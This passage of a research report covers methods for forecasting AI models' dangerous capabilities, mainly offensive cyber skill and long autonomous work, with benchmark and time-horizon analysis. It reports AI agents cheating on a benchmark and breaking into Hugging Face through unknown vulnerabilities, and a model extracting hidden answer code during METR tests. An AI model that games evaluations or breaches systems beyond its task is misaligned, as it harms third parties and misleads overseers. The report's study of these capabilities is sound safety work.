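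Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three tests of agents for January 2026. SWE-bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, Cybench has hacking challenges, and RE-Bench has AI research engineering tasks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. They based the forecasts on release date and Arena rating because most frontier models had both. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for agents with a simple set-up and another for agents with the best published set-up.

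| Test | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

The gap between the two SWE-bench forecasts comes from elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best published set-up. A forecast that leaves out the set-up could be wrong by about 30 percentage points even if it gets the model's general capability right.

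The SWE-bench forecast for the best set-up was about six points too high. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. One possible reason for the overestimate is that the fitted curve rises to 100%, which no agent can reach if some of the tasks are faulty.

The Cybench forecast of 66% appears to have been too low. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved about 76% of the challenges when it had ten attempts at each. Extra attempts make a test easier, so they may explain part of the difference.

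Both forecasts used the same projected Arena rating, so an error in that rating would have pushed both in the same direction. Because the forecasts missed in opposite directions, at least one of the conversions from general capability to a test score must have been off, or the set-ups must have improved at different rates. Two tests are only weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if hacking ability grew faster than general capability implied.

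The RE-Bench forecast was too uncertain to be much use. It was based on eight models, and the 95% interval for when agents would match the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Whether the relationship stays the same

A two-step forecast assumes that the curve fitted to today's models will also fit next year's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested a related assumption on thousands of models, most of them with openly available weights. They estimated the best score developers could be expected to reach with a given amount of initial training computation. They used the 98th percentile as the best score because a few extreme scores would distort the maximum.

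Researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of models from one period and checked whether about 98% of the next period's models fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks (graduate-level science, general knowledge and two kinds of reasoning), the share was within two percentage points of that target. On hard competition mathematics, the curve kept moving up, so more than the expected 2% or so of newer models beat the predicted limit. The curve for instruction-following also moved, but less.

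The periods in this test were only about three months long. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The old limits mostly held for these models too, and mathematics was again the main exception.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated best attainable score on the mathematics benchmark rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. These estimates hold the number of parameters constant but not the training computation, so some of the rise probably comes from training small models for longer.

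Mathematics scores probably predict hacking ability better than general knowledge scores do. In both mathematics and hacking, a program can often check whether the model succeeded, so developers can easily train either skill directly once the initial training is done. A curve fitted to last year's hacking scores could therefore go out of date quickly.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

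*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates how much of each ability a question demands and predicts from these ratings whether a particular model will answer it correctly. The method doesn't need other models' scores on the new test.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved in their absence might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth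 number records how hard it is to guess the answer.

The researchers wrote a detailed rating guide for each scale, with examples at every level, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of question at which it succeeds half the time. To find this, the model's success rate was plotted at each level, using only questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level. Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding many more hard questions would lower the model's average score but should leave its ability level about the same.

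A simple forecast compares the model's ability levels with the task's demands. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2. For their main results, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly.

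They measured accuracy by AUC, the ranking measure that Desai and colleagues also used. Guessing scores 0.5. The average AUC, weighted towards the stronger models, was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but scored 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks and much lower on unfamiliar benchmarks.

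A forecaster predicting danger is usually in the last of these situations, where ADeLe was weakest. AUC fell most for reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because the questions cover too few combinations of demands and too few of them are very hard. But the predicted probabilities stayed fairly accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points. This matters for forecasting an overall score, because the forecast is the average of the probabilities for the individual questions.

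A later summary from the ADeLe Team reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 88% is probably the AUC, which in the 2025 preprint was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model, but those values are for familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUC was about 0.85 or slightly lower for both models.

For dangerous capabilities, ADeLe's main advantage is that people can rate the demands of a task nobody has solved. A hacking test on which every model scores zero provides almost no useful data for a two-step forecast, but a forecaster can still compare its tasks' demands with a model's levels. However, the first version of ADeLe covers only text questions, and very few of them involve acting in a changing environment. Many dangerous tasks require hours of such activity, and none of ADeLe's scales measures how well a model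 recovers from a failed step.

ADeLe also requires a finished model to test, so it replaces only the second step of the forecast. For next year's model, the forecaster would have to extrapolate 18 trends instead of one.

The ratings can also help a forecaster choose subscores. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were meant to measure with those they measured according to the ratings. The greatest overlap was 40%, for a science benchmark, and nine had no overlap. The criteria were strict, since a benchmark counted as measuring an ability only if it included a wide range of difficulty on that ability. Still, a "reasoning" score may predict a dangerous skill because of the knowledge or reading the test requires, and then fail to predict performance on a task that needs only reasoning.

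#### Adding propensities

More ability never makes a model worse at a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* extends ADeLe by giving each task an ideal band for the propensity. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. Even a slight preference for red will make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can prefer red much more strongly and still choose correctly.

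The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves:

probability of success = A × 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − L))) × 1/(1 + exp(−a(U − θ)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a is how sharply the probability of success falls outside it. The factor A rescales the result so that the probability is 1 in the middle of the band. If U is infinite, the formula reduces to the ordinary curve for an ability.

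The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used prompts to push twelve models towards either end of each scale, and most models shifted as instructed. They then added the propensity ratings to ADeLe's 18 ability ratings and predicted answers on six existing benchmarks. AUC rose by 0.019 on unfamiliar benchmarks, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.007). On familiar ones it rose by 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance.

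None of the four propensities is dangerous, and the outcome was still whether the model answered correctly, not whether it did something harmful. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the approach to 28 propensities, each on a scale from −3 to +3. To forecast harmful behaviour, researchers would also need to know whether a propensity measured with short questions predicts what a model does during a long task with real consequences.

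### Indices with several axes

An index can have several axes without anyone rating the tasks. In a two-axis version of the ECI, each model would have two abilities, and each benchmark would have a weight for how much each ability counts. If a hacking test had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a model with abilities of 2 and 0 would get a weighted sum of 1.4, and one with abilities of 0 and 2 would get 0.6. If a single index gave both models the same score, it would hide this difference.

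As in factor analysis, the scores alone can't determine the axes. One analyst might get "knowledge" and "agent skills" where another gets "general ability" and "agents versus exams". Their predictions would be the same, but they would give different explanations of what makes a model dangerous. When most models have scores on only a few benchmarks, even the predictions can depend heavily on the assumptions used to fit the index.

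ADeLe avoids this by defining its scales before anyone looks at the scores. Adding new models can change an old model's level on the ECI, but not on ADeLe's scales. However, the researchers have to choose the scales, and they might leave out an ability that matters. The choice may not be critical, since six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set.

The ADeLe Team argues that several scales predict better than a single index like the ECI. That is plausible, but the 2025 preprint came out before the ECI and mainly compared ADeLe with predictors that used the questions' text. A fair test would apply both methods to the same models and compare their forecasts for a benchmark that neither had used.

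Epoch AI's domain indices are a simpler compromise. Unlike the software and mathematics indices, the cyber index includes many benchmarks that are not in the general ECI, so a forecaster can compare general capability with hacking ability using partly different scores. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

Principal components beyond the first are less useful for forecasting models that don't exist yet. In the data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the first three components accounted for about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with training computation. A forecaster could project general capability from a planned training run, but would have little basis for projecting the other two components. Those would become useful once the model had scores on some tests.

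### A skill the ECI did not predict

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models divide a limited budget of output or actions among several problems. Each model got six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a shared budget of either 20% or 80% of what that model normally used on such a set.

The researchers also ran each problem separately with different budgets, and used the results to calculate how many problems the model could have solved if it had divided its allowance in the best way. The gap ratio is the share of this total that the model failed to achieve. For example, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 0.72 mathematics problems with the tighter allowance and no tools, but could have solved 1.28 with the best division. Its gap ratio was (1.28 − 0.72)/1.28 = 44%.

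The ECI did not predict this ratio. Models within 3 ECI points of each other differed in gap ratio by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the pair, while those more than 4 points apart differed by 12 to 19. On the mathematics test with the tighter allowance and no tools, the model with the highest ECI had the largest gap ratio.

The main results cover only six models, all released at about the same time, so even a real relationship with general capability would be hard to detect. The gap ratio also depends strongly on the token budget (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-5.5 had the largest gap ratio on the mathematics test under the tighter budget and the smallest under the looser one. Its tighter budget was extremely small, allowing only 38 tokens per mathematics problem if split equally.

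The gap ratio also differs from a raw score because it compares a model with its own best possible result, which by design removes much of the effect of general capability. A strong model and a weak one can both fall 20% short of their best possible results, even though the strong one solves far more problems. The ECI could therefore predict the number of problems solved quite well but fail to predict the gap ratio.

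Dividing effort well could matter for some dangerous tasks. An agent attacking a network has to decide which of several possible weaknesses to pursue and when to give up on one. Most benchmarks give each problem its own budget, so neither a coding subscore nor a general index built from them would measure how well a model makes those decisions.

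## Cyberoffence

Hacking is a good capability for testing these forecasting methods because Epoch AI has gathered more than thirty benchmarks of it, and a program can often check whether an attack worked.

### Finding flaws, exploiting them and chaining attacks

A cyberattack combines several skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into an attack, for instance by working out which input makes the computer run the attacker's code. To take over a company's whole network, an attacker also has to chain dozens of steps, using each compromised computer to reach the next.

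Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* gives a longer list of skills, including researching the target, writing malware, staying hidden and tricking employees. Irregular also points out that the same skill can differ a lot between settings. For example, breaking into a website that one can only probe from outside is a different job from attacking known software on an office computer.

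The tests cover these skills unevenly. The table lists some of the main tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, the network in the last row.

| Skill | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of one of 1,507 past flaws |
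| Exploit development | ExploitBench | Gain up to 16 increasing powers over the V8 engine, ending with running its own code |
| Exploit development | ExploitGym | Run its own code by using one of 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other programs |
| Discovery and exploitation | SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 405 smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency |
| Separate skills in small systems | Cybench | Solve 40 professional-level capture-the-flag challenges |
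| Chaining | The Last Ones | Take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps |

In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so a "hacking" score mostly reflects exploit development. Benchmarks test the ability to stay hidden even less. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

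### Why coding and reasoning should help

Much of hacking is programming. Finding a flaw involves reading unfamiliar code and working out how it handles unexpected input. Writing an exploit takes low-level programming and a lot of debugging. Reasoning and planning should matter more in long attacks, where the model has to keep track of what it has tried and choose what to do next.

Irregular calls it "probably true" that coding and cyber skills correlate highly in AI systems, but it leaves coding out of its taxonomy, partly because cyber tests already measure it implicitly. For example, a model given network recordings, traffic logs and configuration files may have to write a program to read them before it can start. Irregular also leaves out planning, although weak planning often holds models back.

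A coding score might predict a cyber score partly because the cyber test is itself a coding test. This overlap is not a problem for forecasting if real attacks need the same kind of coding. But it gives no reason to expect the coding score to predict how well a model hides from defenders or writes a convincing phishing email.

### How Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI

The general Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) contains almost no cyber benchmarks, which makes it a fair baseline for forecasting hacking ability. To build the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general collection and fits them all together, which gives each cyber benchmark a difficulty and a slope on the ECI scale. As with the software and mathematics indices, Epoch AI then re-estimates each model's capability from the cyber scores alone. It repeats the calculation on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to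 get a 90% interval.

Some scores need adjusting first, because no model could reach 100%. ExploitGym includes flaws that may not allow a full attack. Its creators estimate that 60–70% of the flaws do allow one, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score in its June analysis. A raw score of 30% then counts as 46%. The results were much the same with any ceiling of at least 50%.

Because of the joint fit, the Cyber ECI, like the other domain indices, can't show whether one field is progressing faster than another. If every model's hacking ability had risen twice as fast as its general capability, the fit would give the cyber benchmarks steeper slopes, and the Cyber ECI would still rise at about the same pace as the general one. The index can reveal a sudden jump by one model, or a developer whose models are consistently better at hacking than expected from their general scores.

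#### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI reports the jumps in months ahead of the cyber trend, which can be roughly converted into points. According to Epoch AI, the best general score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The Cyber ECI is designed to rise at about the same pace, so one month corresponds to about 1.2 points. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, or 8 points (90% interval: roughly 3.5 to 15). GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, or about 3 points (interval: roughly 1 to 6). On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, an extra 8 points would raise a predicted score from 50% to 69%.

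These figures are relative to a trend over time, whereas a residual is relative to the model's general capability. Three models that Epoch AI compared in September 2026 give a rough idea of how large residuals can be. The table combines index values from Epoch AI with ExploitGym scores from OpenAI's launch announcement.

| Model | General ECI | Software index | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | 42.4% |
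| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | 30.3% |

With the 65% ceiling and a slope of 0.1, Astra's lead over Sol on ExploitGym is equivalent to 7.6 capability points. Its lead on the general index is only 4 points, which leaves a residual of 3.6 points relative to Sol. With a slope of 0.2, the ExploitGym lead is only 3.8 points and the residual is close to zero. With either slope, Fable 5.1 is about 2 points worse at exploits than its general score implies.

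For these two models, the software index predicts exploit-writing ability less well than the general index does. It puts Fable 5.1 three points ahead of Astra, although Astra is clearly the better exploit writer. Two models are too few to show whether software scores help in general, but a forecaster who relied on them in September would have wrongly considered Fable 5.1 the greater concern.

### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

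Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. Within weeks, that estimate looked far too long. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 out of 10 attempts, compared with 3 out of 10 for Mythos Preview, and had beaten Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag challenges.

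Part of the explanation is that AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Several of the other benchmarks in the comparison were nearly saturated, so they could not have shown a large difference.

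Ten attempts are too few to rank the models by completions alone. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* stresses how uncertain the original comparison of 3 completions with 2 was, and even 6 completions against 3 gives p = 0.37 in a standard significance test. The exploit benchmarks provide stronger evidence for a jump.

#### Exploitation

In Epoch AI's analysis, the April version of Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-Bench and AISI's simulated networks. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, earlier models could rarely turn a flaw into an attack that ran code of their choosing, while Mythos Preview often did, even with minimal information about the flaw.

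The seven-month lead also makes Anthropic's forecast about its rivals look more reasonable. A model exactly on the old trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, close to the early end of the forecast's 6-to-18-month range.

#### Discovery

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

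Some evidence suggests that they would have. The security start-up AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one more low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on a par with elite security researchers.

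Mythos Preview's clearer advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms, because it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to exploit it. Getting better at writing exploits can therefore make a model's search for flaws more useful even if it doesn't notice more of them, which a forecaster who treats "hacking" as one skill would miss.

### Would general scores have predicted it?

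General scores would probably have predicted only part of the jump, because Mythos Preview improved on many tests but unevenly. According to Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, Anthropic's published results showed huge gains in cyber tests, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. A forecast based on the average gain would have been too low for cyber.

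Software scores would have come closer. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, and AISI calculated from METR's data that this length doubled every 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and every 4 months with it. If the trend is based on about ten evenly spaced models, a shift of this size means Mythos Preview was very roughly three months ahead of it. That lead is noticeable, but less than half of the model's seven-month lead on the Cyber ECI.

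Even this comparison assumes that the forecaster already had Mythos Preview's software scores. A forecaster in 2025 would have had to extend the software trend as well, and so would have missed the software lead too. The early version of Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general ECI, so nobody can calculate its residual directly.

### Where the skill came from

Anthropic attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. According to Hexaware's *Mythos Measured* (2026), Anthropic says it discovered the skill during testing and had not designed for it. Millidge suspects instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning, though he calls this highly speculative and has no inside information.

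Millidge argues that hacking suits this kind of training well, because there is plenty of free software to practise on and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the isolated computer environments it used to train coding agents, as well as cyber tests from its safety work that it could have turned into training tasks. He also argues that larger models trained on more text usually improve modestly at everything, while a sharp rise in one skill usually comes from training on that skill, as had happened with competition mathematics and programming.

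The uneven pattern of gains fits his account but does not establish it. Training on ordinary software tasks could also improve a model's performance at hacking more than its performance in history or medicine. All-or-nothing scoring on exploit benchmarks can also exaggerate the difference.

Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so its denial deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. However, ordinary software training can include finding and fixing security bugs, which developers may not think of as training to hack. This could raise hacking scores by more than one would predict from a general coding benchmark.

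#### What each account means for a forecast

If Anthropic is right, hacking ability should follow from coding ability and autonomy. A forecaster could then fit the relationship on existing models and use it to predict the next model's hacking ability. Other developers' models would acquire the skill when they reached the same level of coding ability and autonomy, even if the developers were only trying to build better coding agents.

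If Millidge is right, the jump depended on a decision about training, so a general index would give little warning of a similar one. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and Millidge thinks Mythos Preview could do so because it was already good at coding. A high coding score would then identify models that could become strong hackers with a few months of training, even if they are still mediocre at hacking, which is not how forecasters usually interpret the score. To predict which of these models will become strong hackers, a forecaster would have to ask the developer what it is training them on.

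He also expects that existing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, could reach a similar level within about a year if someone trained them this way. By October 2026, Epoch AI put the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed models on the Cyber ECI, roughly level with where the closed models were around the time of Mythos Preview or shortly before it. GLM-5.3 could also build working one-click attacks on Firefox, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

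This progress fits both accounts, because open-weight models were also getting better at everything else. The size of the lag is a little more informative. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the general index between January and May 2026. A longer lag in hacking would make sense if the leading closed developers had trained their models on it directly. But the two estimates cover different months, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to general benchmarks, which would make the general lag look too short. In its own cyber tests, AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025.

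#### Evidence that would decide between them

Anthropic could largely settle the matter by describing the tasks it used in training. It could also test the checkpoints it saved along the way. Hacking and coding scores that rose together throughout would support the general explanation, while a jump in hacking scores when security tasks were introduced would support Millidge's. The cleanest experiment would be to train two models that differ only in whether their training included security tasks.

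Comparing the two versions of Mythos Preview adds a little to this evidence. The later version performed much better on AISI's simulated networks, so later training probably improved the skill substantially. However, AISI's results don't show what that training contained, and more practice at ordinary coding might have had the same effect.

Outsiders can instead compare models from several developers. Among models with similar coding scores, they could compare the hacking scores of those whose developers report training on security tasks with the scores of the rest. If the residuals were consistently higher in the first group, a forecaster should add information about training to the formula. This comparison would take years to become reliable because there are so few frontier developers and they disclose so little.

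### Cyber time horizons

Unlike the Cyber ECI, time horizons can show how fast hacking ability is growing, because their units have a meaning outside the index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% horizon of three hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert about three hours.

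Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks in June 2025 and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, which was doubling about every five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, later ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had horizons of about three hours in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

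Going from 6 minutes to 3 hours in about eight months would mean doubling about every seven weeks. Neither study found growth nearly that fast. Peters gave models only one attempt at each task, and the two studies used different tasks and estimates of human time, so most of the difference probably comes from how they measured. A forecaster should follow one set of tasks over time rather than combine results from several.

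| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR's software tasks, calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months |

Growth estimates depend heavily on the starting date. Lyptus's estimates imply 2.3-fold yearly growth since 2019 and 4.3-fold yearly growth for models since 2024. AISI revised its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The newer AISI estimate covers models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model keeps that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

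Before Mythos Preview, general capability predicted this growth fairly well. Epoch AI notes that when it launched its general index, a gain of 5 points went with a doubling of METR's software horizon. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, which is close to the 4.7 months AISI found for hacking. This agreement doesn't prove that either trend causes the other.

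Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Six more months of growth at the faster rate would give about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of the six.

The two models also rarely failed AISI's tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours, so these tasks can't establish the models' limits. Experts had been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and on few of the longest ones. AISI therefore treats it as an open question whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

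### Token budgets

A model's hacking score depends heavily on its token budget, the limit testers set on how much text it may produce while working. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons. AISI knows this limit understates what the models can do, but without it they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On The Last Ones, AISI allows 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

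Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a token budget of 2 million and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference is equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than Mythos Preview's lead on the Cyber ECI.

Some of this gain may come from second attempts rather than the larger token budget. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the failed tasks with the larger budget. A model with a 50% chance of passing a task would pass it 75% of the time under that procedure, even if the extra tokens made no difference. Rerunning every task with 10 million tokens would separate the two effects.

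Token budgets can distort a trend as well as a single score. AISI found that recent models benefit more from large budgets than older ones do. A fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps the comparison consistent but understates the newer models' advantage, so the capabilities available to a well-funded attacker are probably growing faster than the estimates in the table. Budgets also complicate forecasts from coding scores, because a score measured with a small budget may not reflect how well a model uses the large budget that a long attack requires.

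The tools around the model can matter as much as the budget. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which novices and technically skilled people had eight hours to solve hard capture-the-flag challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025. Both groups found the challenges very difficult. RAND reports that people without cyber expertise can now solve all of them by using a coding agent, which runs commands itself instead of giving advice. The models also improved in the meantime, so the agent explains only part of the improvement in results.

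### Attacks on better-defended systems

High scores on these tests do not translate directly into successful attacks on real organisations. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but in testing it never completed an attack on a hardened target without help. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI reported that Sol and a stronger unreleased model had carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark and used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

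Alexander Barry argues in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to expect that AI models could carry out such a break-in. That argument is easier to make after the event, but the capability forecast did not need to be precise to be useful. OpenAI's tests, in which attacks on hardened targets failed, need not contradict Barry's argument, because a stronger model took part in the break-in and Hugging Face's defences may have been weaker than those in the tests.

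AISI has since moved to harder tests. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built. AISI had not planted a flaw in the network, so the models had to discover a way in as well as exploit it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

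## Long autonomous work and self-replication

A model would have to work for hours without help to carry out a cyberattack with dozens of steps, earn money online, or copy itself to new computers and keep the copies running. Forecasters have more data on long unsupervised work than on most dangerous abilities because METR has measured it in dozens of models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

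The set of tasks that METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The longest takes a person about 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

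probability of success = 1/(1 + exp(−s(ln H − ln t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compiles METR data in which GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 203 minutes and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes. These horizons imply an s of 0.83, and the curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at about 90% of 15-minute tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent check on the 50% figure.

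The estimates for recent models are rough. METR (2026) had 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. Two months later, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable on this task set.

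The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A forecast within a factor of two of METR's figure is therefore about as good as the measurement.

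Cheating can make the measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, and a forecaster could not anticipate this effect from a benchmark index.

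### Predicting the horizon from a general index

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability index, the basis of the ECI, could predict time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85. Their formula, with the horizon in minutes and capability C on the index's original scale, is

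time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's C of 2.65 gives a horizon of 181 minutes. METR's estimate was 138 minutes at the time and 214 after its January revision. Claude Opus 4's C of 2.26 gives 43 minutes, half the 86 that METR had measured. Errors of this size are compatible with a high R² because horizons vary so much. They range from 4 minutes to 12 hours across the 19 models in Donahue's table, so even an R² of 0.85 would leave a typical error of nearly a factor of two.

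Most single benchmarks did worse than the index. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, well above the index, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Five other benchmarks beat the index, but none of the six had data for more than 13 models, about half as many as the index had.

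The software bugs in SWE-bench Verified resemble METR's tasks much more than science questions do. Yet the benchmark's R² on the held-out models was negative, meaning its forecasts were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model. This is weak evidence against coding scores in general, because R² can easily be negative when the held-out models are few and similar.

Donahue repeated the comparison with newer models, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its horizon from the others. The typical error was 22% for an index fitted to all 19 models, 33% for GPQA Diamond with 17 models and 40% for SWE-bench Verified with 14. The index's error fell to 9% when Donahue used only the 14 models released since September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The 22% figure is fairer to compare with GPQA Diamond's 33%, since both cover old and new models, and it makes the index better,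 but not by a large margin.

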